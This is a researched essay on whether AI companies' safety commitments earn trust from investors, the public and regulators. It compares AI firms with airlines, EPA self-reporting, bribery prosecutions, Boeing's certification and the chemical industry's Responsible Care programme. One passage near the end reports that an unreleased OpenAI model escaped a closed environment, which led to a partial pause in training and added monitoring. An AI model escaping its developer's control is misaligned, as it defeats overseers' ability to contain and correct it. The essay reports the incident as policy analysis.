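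Anthropic's prospectus hints that the company did not expect investors to pay much for caution. Mowshowitz thought it played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be a strange choice if Anthropic believed that investors would pay more for shares in a company prepared to make them. He also noted Anthropic's position that it would not slow down at the frontier alone, so any slowdown would have to happen across the industry.

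Anthropic's founders have more to lose from a scandal now that the company's shares are traded. Each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them at least $2 billion. But a long delay to a new model could cut the price by just as much. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are bad for profits, "the stock price will react." A high share price therefore gives the founders a reason to avoid both accidents and the delays that might prevent them.

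### The public and the lesson from the airlines

The public has become more suspicious of AI while Anthropic has been talking about safety. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before. Trust in how businesses use AI had fallen after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. Pew found that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast.

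These polls asked about AI in general, so they don't show whether people trust Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google. Someone might think AI does more harm than good and still prefer the company that admits it. People who know of no difference between the companies might distrust them all.

Gioino thinks Anthropic's warnings are part of the problem. Airlines learned to keep safety out of their advertising because mentioning it makes people think of crashes. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this tradition in the 1980s, when it assured passengers that it was safe during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. One aviation security expert said this finally convinced the industry to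 stop using the word "safe."

An Anthropic television advertisement did nearly everything the airlines avoided, showing a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he first thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that engineers, business customers and investors take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, but thinks the general public learns from them only that AI is frightening.

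Dario Amodei has said that people distrust AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because of warnings from him and other chief executives. There is little evidence for either explanation. The polls show that opinion got worse but not why, and job losses, new data centres and AI's failures also gave people reasons to be unhappy.

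The comparison with airlines is imperfect too. Pan Am's campaign could hardly have caused the bombing, and an airline that had never mentioned safety would also have lost passengers after one. Airlines can also say little about safety because governments inspect them and investigate their crashes. AI companies have much less outside supervision, so a company that stayed silent would leave people with even less information about its safety. Some sellers also do well by talking about danger. Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests works because car buyers already know that cars crash and want one that will protect them.

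Even if Gioino is right, Anthropic could gain from its warnings. Suppose it has 20% of a market, and its warnings scare away a tenth of all customers. It would have more customers than before if its share of those remaining rose above about 22%. Its rivals would lose customers, although they had no say in the warnings. A company can therefore profit from a reputation for safety while lowering trust in its industry.

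## Does it earn the trust of governments?

Officials can reward a careful company in ways that customers cannot. An agency with too few inspectors may send them to other companies, and a prosecutor may settle for a smaller fine. Legislators who know little about a technology may ask the company what the law should require.

These favours can be good for the public if the company deserves them, since inspectors who skip a clean factory have more time for a dirty one. If the company doesn't deserve them, officials are scrutinising it too little. Governments haven't inspected or fined frontier AI companies often enough to show which case is more common, so the best measurements come from studies of pollution and bribery.

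### Fewer inspections for companies that confess

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to reduce or waive penalties for companies that found their own violations, reported them promptly and fixed them. The agency did not promise fewer inspections, and one inspector said he would be more suspicious of a facility that reported itself, because it was "probably making mistakes in other areas."

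*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that, on average, regulators moved their enforcement away from companies that had reported their own violations. Those companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they seem to have deserved the lighter treatment.

In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short (2008) compared 688 facilities that had self-reported a violation with about 19,300 that had not. They matched facilities in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the report. They then followed each one for up to five years. The matching matters because facilities were more likely to self-report if regulators had recently been paying attention to them, and inspections of those facilities might have fallen later anyway.

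The table compares changes at facilities that confessed with changes at similar facilities that didn't. A clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the report or the two years before it.

| Yearly number of | All facilities | Clean record | Earlier violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No detectable change |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | −20% | −23% | No detectable change |

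Inspectors rewarded the facilities that went on to improve and kept watching the others. They could do this because they had years of their own records to compare with what each facility had admitted.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because companies file the figures on toxic releases themselves and some of the decline could be a change in reporting. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big field, small potatoes* that the typical violation companies reported under the policy was relatively minor. These violations were more likely to involve reporting failures, and less likely to involve emissions, than those the EPA found itself. A company might therefore earn some trust by disclosing a minor paperwork violation.

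Even so, confessing to a violation is a riskier signal than joining most voluntary schemes, because it gives the regulator evidence against the company and a reason to look for more. Toffel and Short point out that most earlier research had found little connection between voluntary schemes and how companies behaved.

An AI company that publishes its models' failures takes a similar risk, but officials have no comparable records to check its disclosures against.

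### Smaller fines for companies with a good name

Prosecutors seem to be less discerning than the EPA's inspectors. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) studied 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 in which American companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. Nearly all these cases end in a negotiated settlement, which leaves prosecutors a lot of discretion. The official guidelines tie the penalty mainly to how much money the company made from the bribes.

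Hong and colleagues compared each penalty with that income and with the company's score for social responsibility. The score came from a commercial research firm that graded companies on about 60 points, such as how much they gave to charity and whether they funded their staff's pensions. A company that scored better than about five-sixths of its industry paid about 30% less than an average company, a saving of about $6.6 million on the average penalty of $22 million.

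Perhaps responsible companies had paid less serious bribes, in ways the case records didn't show. To test this, Hong and colleagues used the length of each state's legal code. Companies based in states with unusually long codes for their population tended to have better scores, but a long home-state code should have little effect on a bribe that a foreign subsidiary pays abroad. When they used only the differences in scores that came from code length, the estimated discount rose to 65%, or $14.3 million.

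That figure is probably too high. It comes from reading a difference in logarithms as a percentage, which is nearly right only for small effects. Converted exactly, the discount is about 48%, or $10.5 million. Hong and colleagues also had to estimate the income from bribes in 48 of the 131 cases. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), an earlier version of the study, put the saving at only about $2 million. Companies with a good name paid less in all these estimates, but the size of the saving varies.

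The discount is hard to justify, because the companies with better scores had made no less money from their bribes and were no more likely to have turned themselves in. Hong and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one area improves people's opinion of them in another. Prosecutors may give an admired company the benefit of the doubt. They may also expect a jury to do the same, which would let the company bargain harder.

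A halo could help an AI company in the same way. Officials who admired its research on catastrophic risks might go easier on it over a breach of privacy, although the research is little evidence of how the company handles customers' data. There are no fines to compare yet. Anthropic's reputation for safety has not kept it out of the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry, which also covers OpenAI.

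### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying new aircraft, because it has too few engineers to check everything. From 2009, it trusted Boeing to choose and manage the Boeing employees who did this work. They worked on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

One of the aircraft they helped to certify was the 737 MAX. Its new program, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and one faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some FAA officials assessing it did not know how much it had changed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

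The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

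Delegation was only one cause. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived a stricter regulator too. But the FAA had delegated so much of the checking to Boeing that it had fewer ways to discover the deception. The EPA's inspectors visited trusted facilities less often but didn't stop, so they could still find out if they had been wrong to trust them.

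In December 2020, Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes by requiring the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who does certification work on the agency's behalf. It did not end this delegation, which would have required far more government engineers. Governments that want to check frontier AI models have a similar shortage of specialists, so they will probably rely on people the companies pay. The 737 MAX case suggests that it matters a great deal who picks those people and whether they can safely report bad news.

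### How company policies became state law

AI companies have had the most success in influencing the rules. They began by publishing safety frameworks that legislators could copy, before any of the companies wrote a bill.

California's governor vetoed the state's first major AI safety bill in 2024. SB 53, which passed the next year, was much closer to what the leading companies were already doing. Legislators noted in its findings that major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law made a framework compulsory for the largest developers, and New York followed with a similar law.

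The legislators let each company write its own safety tests and required the company to follow them, instead of writing the tests themselves as governments do for car emissions. This gave an advantage to companies that had already published frameworks voluntarily, because they had less to change.

Supporters of the race to the top can fairly count this as a success, because a promise that a company could drop at any time became a legal duty. Critics can reply that the companies had defined what counted as a reasonable law. They can both be right, because a law modelled on existing practice is easier to pass and unlikely to require the best-known companies to do much more than they already do.

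### The draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

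The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds resemble those in California's laws.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a draft bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not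 laws on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Anthropic had long said that being a leading AI company would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to push for strong rules. Hashim thought it had used that influence to protect its business.

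One of the main complaints was about the evaluators. A company could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The rule on payment wouldn't prevent this, since an evaluator could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

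The condition that a risk be imminent is also a poor fit for the dangers Anthropic talks about most. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control within two years. Many people would want to stop its release, but the government might not be able to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

Involving a judge is defensible, because a government that could block any model it disliked could use that power against its political opponents, and Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration since February. A single federal law would also spare companies from following different rules in every state. But neither argument is a reason to let evaluators work without a licence.

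Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. This answered only the objection about state laws, not those about the limits on blocking a model or the lack of licensing.

In December Dario Amodei gave a different account, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported. He acknowledged mistakes and said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the result. If his account is accurate, the draft is weak evidence of what he personally wants from the law. It is better evidence that some congressional offices were turning to Anthropic for legal language, and that the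 company had not supervised the work closely.

The draft probably weakened Anthropic's standing with people who had treated it as an ally. It is less clear whether it hurt the company with legislators, who are used to businesses asking for favorable rules.

### The Pentagon dispute

The military at first placed unusual trust in Anthropic. Until early 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI company whose models the Pentagon had approved for classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. It worked on those systems with the data analysis company Palantir and other military contractors.

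In February the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The administration also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its work with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

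Consumers rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, and it won praise from sources an AI safety company might not expect. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applauded the company for standing up to the government despite penalties that could cripple it.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, was much less impressed. She agreed that language models make too many mistakes for use in weapons, but said Amodei had "caused this mess." In her view, Anthropic had exaggerated the technology's abilities more than any other company had, and was now objecting because the military had believed it. She put half the blame on the Pentagon for firing the people who would have advised it better.

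If Cummings is right, Anthropic's reputation helped create the dispute. When a company warns that its model is dangerously powerful, it also tells generals that the model is powerful. A company that wants officials to be cautious may need to talk as much about what its models get wrong as about how powerful they are.

The dispute grew over the following months. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had expelled Anthropic "forever." According to Fortune (2026), the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI supplier.

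Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with the company. According to Nolan, the court ruled that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case, upholding by two votes to one a designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

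The appeals ruling is awkward for any AI company that sells to the military and wants to be known as careful. Safety usually requires the developer to keep enough control over a model to correct faults and refuse dangerous requests. The Pentagon argued that a supplier with this kind of control might interfere with its operations, so a safeguard that reassures other customers, such as hospitals, can worry the military.

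Anthropic warned investors about this kind of hostility when it filed to go public in October. Its prospectus said that its positions on safety could provoke "political backlash," and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks the prospectus describes. Much of the backlash had already happened. Nationalisation is more speculative, though the company's own warnings could be used to argue for it. A government could reasonably ask why a private company should own a technology that might kill everyone.

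### Why some officials reward caution and others punish it

Officials' favour seems to depend more on whether a company's caution helps them do their jobs than on how careful they think the company is. The EPA's inspectors wanted fewer violations and had too little time to look for them, so a facility that policed itself saved them work. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would not restrict what the military did, so Anthropic's caution was an obstacle.

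The government's behaviour in June supports this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency that month to help with offensive cyber operations. The agency is part of the department that Hegseth said had permanently expelled Anthropic. Officials who needed the company's models apparently found a way to keep working with it, whatever they thought of its principles.

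Politics mattered as well. If Altman was right that OpenAI's contract contained the same main limits, the limits alone can't explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI and punished Anthropic. The contracts may have differed in who could enforce the limits, or officials may have resented a public refusal from a company they already disliked. David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, reposted a comment that called its troubles a "Hype Tax." A different administration might have ended the contract without trying to damage the company.

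Political goodwill is a poor reason for an AI company to stay careful, because the company can't know which officials it will face in five years or what they will want. It might even win more favour by dropping a safeguard that an important agency finds inconvenient.

A better way for legislators to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether it supports rules that would burden it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was modest evidence, because it already did much of what the law requires. Support for licensed evaluators whom it could not choose would be stronger evidence, because a careless company would have more to lose from them. Such evaluators would also begin to give officials an independent record of each company's conduct, like the one the EPA's inspectors had.

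## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

AI companies have kept many of their safety commitments at least in part, but they have weakened or dropped several that might have been the most burdensome. Two groups have scored many companies, mainly on what the companies publish. Individual promises by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are clearer evidence of what companies do when a commitment becomes inconvenient.

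### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

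The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give Palantir zero in the first and full marks in the second. A low score may reflect prudence, since describing defences in detail helps thieves. But at least one company had published something on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

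For most of the commitments, a zero may mean only that a company kept its promise without publishing the evidence. The exception is the commitment to report publicly, because a company that didn't publish what it promised to has broken that promise. The average score for public reporting was 64%. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which also helps sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published adequate reports of their safety tests.

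Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full or nearly full marks even though they don't make models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed how the companies behaved. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' usual practices were already closer to what they promised. If so, they may have got credit for keeping promises that required little change.

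### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager of Oxford, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

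| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Plans for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

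The institute also campaigns on AI safety, and its chair, Max Tegmark, has publicly condemned Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. A company could therefore lose marks by disagreeing with the institute.

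Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Mistral's complaint about its grade may be fair. But the experts ranked Anthropic first, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain the ranking.

The Index's most important finding is its experts' report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Anyone can check this without relying on the Index's grades by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI, for example, now allows itself to relax its requirements depending on what competitors do. All four companies had also banned military uses of their models, but reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

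OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so Anthropic didn't start the trend. But Anthropic's retreat may have made it easier for other companies to do the same, and one expert said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

Russell went further than the evidence when he said, in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the Index, that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The new frameworks give companies more freedom to do that, but they don't show that companies plan to.

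Anthropic's overall score barely changed after it dropped the pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given it 2.64, almost the same as its score a year later. The two editions used different indicators, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. An average over six areas can easily hide the loss of one important promise, and the experts still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

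The Index also shows that a company can keep a vague promise without achieving much. Companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, but the promise was about public releases. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had already been using a model widely for some time when outside testers finished their work. That would be soon enough to protect the public from a dangerous product, but too late to prevent harm inside the company.

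The clearest breach in the Index is by Mistral and Z.ai, which are not among the best-known AI companies. In May 2024 they signed the Seoul commitments (Z.ai was then called Zhipu), agreeing to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Neither had published one by June 2026, which can be confirmed without interpreting vague wording or guessing at motives.

### Three promises compared

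The promises by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all date from 2023, but they turned out differently.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling superintelligence | Publish reports on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Pause training if its safeguards weren't ready |
| What it did | Reportedly gave the main team far less, then disbanded it | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a short report three weeks later | Removed the commitment |
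| Explanation | Safety researchers would work within its wider research arm | The release was experimental | A company that paused alone could make the world less safe |
| Verdict | Probably broken | Partly kept | Openly revised |

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted it had no way to control such a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to solve the problem within four years. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the work over those four years. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models.

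The team never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

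Most of the sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman and lost the fight that followed. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, so the company's promise to the public had apparently come to depend on his standing. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

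OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasised testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm. This could have been sensible, since researchers who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more. It also made the promise harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose computing power anyone could count.

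The wording had been vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or only 1% or 2% a year until the last. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% a year for three years and still kept its promise by giving it 17% in the fourth, which would not end until July 2027.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then doubled every year, a yearly amount equal to 5% of the first year's total would be about 0.6% of the fourth year's. OpenAI had promised much less than the fifth of its resources that many people probably imagined when they heard "20%".

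OpenAI probably broke the promise. The insiders' accounts agree with what Leike said publicly, and if OpenAI had devoted close to 20% to alignment, it could have answered Kahn by publishing a figure. OpenAI could argue that it made the promise to a field of research and not to one team. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company might count, and outsiders can't verify the total.

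Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score for conduct up to the end of 2024, a period that includes the months when managers reportedly refused the team's requests. OpenAI could do well on this broad survey without keeping its most specific promise, the 20%, because that promise was not one of the White House commitments.

### Google's late report

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to all users of its Gemini app within days. It published no safety report with the model. A Google executive told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the company had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish the report when the model became generally available.

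Google published a six-page report on the model on 16 April, 22 days after releasing it. Critics complained that the report contained very little about dangerous abilities, and Google added more detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by a campaign group, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and that outside testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had examined the model.

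In 2023, Google promised the White House that its public reports would cover the safety tests it had conducted, including tests for dangerous abilities when disclosing them was responsible. The promise had no deadline, and Google eventually published a report, so it partly kept the promise. For earlier models, Wang and colleagues credited Google with six of the seven kinds of public reporting they looked for.

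Google's calling the release experimental is a weak excuse, because anyone could use the model for free. Outsiders need a safety report most in the first weeks, when they know least about a model. If Google had finished its tests, it could have published the main results on the first day without delaying the release. Otherwise, millions of people were using a model that it had not fully tested.

### What Anthropic removed

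Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy divided models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures.

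The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February is organised differently. The first chapter contains recommendations for the whole industry, and the next two cover Anthropic's own safety plans and its risk reports. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to competitors.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic must pause | Anthropic may consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors |
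| Strict safeguards | Required of Anthropic | Partly recommended to the whole industry |
| Anthropic's own plans | Safeguards fixed in advance for each level | Goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against |
| Reports on overall risk | Not a regular requirement | Every three to six months, with outside review |

Time magazine reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. These conditions are much harder for outsiders to check than the old one, because Anthropic's leaders decide whether they are met. The company could avoid a delay by judging that a rival was slightly ahead.

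The new policy does give outsiders more information. According to Anthropic, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the risk reports, and independent reviewers can examine them. Anthropic gave up a promise about its actions and made more promises about disclosure. The new promises will be easier to check, because anyone can notice a missing report, but they require less of the company.

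Semafor reported that a board member defended the change by saying Anthropic should respond flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast." The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He expected to want to break free, so he needed ropes he couldn't untie. The old policy was meant to restrain Anthropic in the same way if it was tempted to keep up with its rivals.

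It is more accurate to say that Anthropic openly revised the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy than that it broke them. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published the new text. It had always presented the policy as something it would update, and there is no clear evidence that it trained a model when the old policy required it to stop. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Others have used the change as evidence that its safety branding misleads.

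Anthropic could have revised the policy more fairly by giving a few months' notice, so that employees, customers and officials could object first. It published the new version on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the old commitment learned of its removal only once it was gone. Anthropic lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so anyone checking whether it kept a promise first has to work out which version applied at the time.

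### The defence from competition

Anthropic's main defence is that a promise to pause may not make anyone safer if only one company keeps it. In an announcement quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this could create "a world that is less safe." The least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would fall behind. Anthropic also said it had hoped the industry would agree about the risks, but this had not happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

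A pause by Anthropic could make the world more dangerous if its rivals became less careful as a result. Suppose its rivals together have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic would raise the total to 11% by training a model without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic paused, its rivals might become less careful because no leading company would be showing that stricter safeguards are practical. The pause would increase the total risk if the rivals' risk rose to 12%, but it would still be worthwhile if their risk rose only to 10.5%.

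Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer. Every other company in the race can make the same argument. If they all accept it, they all continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

Anthropic's warnings that it might relax its safety commitments changed between versions of its policy. The first version, from September 2023, said the company might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That exception was very narrow, and ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press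 the US government to act.

Anthropic had warned about competition more than a year before it dropped its commitment to pause, though not when it first made that commitment. To use the 2024 exception, Anthropic would have had to judge that a particular rival was creating a serious risk. Removing the commitment was simpler and applied to far more situations. The founders can't have been surprised by competition, since they had left OpenAI partly over concerns about putting products ahead of safety.

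The defence doesn't help the other two companies much. OpenAI attached no condition about rivals to its 20% promise, and it did not blame competition when it disbanded the team. Giving alignment researchers more computing power would have left less for new products, but OpenAI knew that when it chose that figure. Google would have lost hardly any ground to its competitors by publishing a safety report on time.

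OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence that a company can slow down alone for a while. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a closed environment. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its compute use, and Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

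Anthropic, which had given up its pause commitment, kept going, while OpenAI, whose framework allowed it to follow its competitors, paused some of its training. The pause doesn't seem to have ruined OpenAI commercially, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI that quarter. But the pause was only partial, and it came after a frightening accident. A longer pause, before anything had gone wrong, would be a harder test of Anthropic's argument.

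Companies could also promise to stop if their rivals do. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if several leading companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could check on one another. This condition addresses the worry about falling behind, but the promise is much less useful because the companies had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

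### A longer record from the chemical industry

Other industries have been making voluntary safety promises long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. American companies responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. The industry's main trade association required its members to take part, but those who didn't improve faced no penalty.

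King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for each plant's size and type of work, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that industries have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit penalties.

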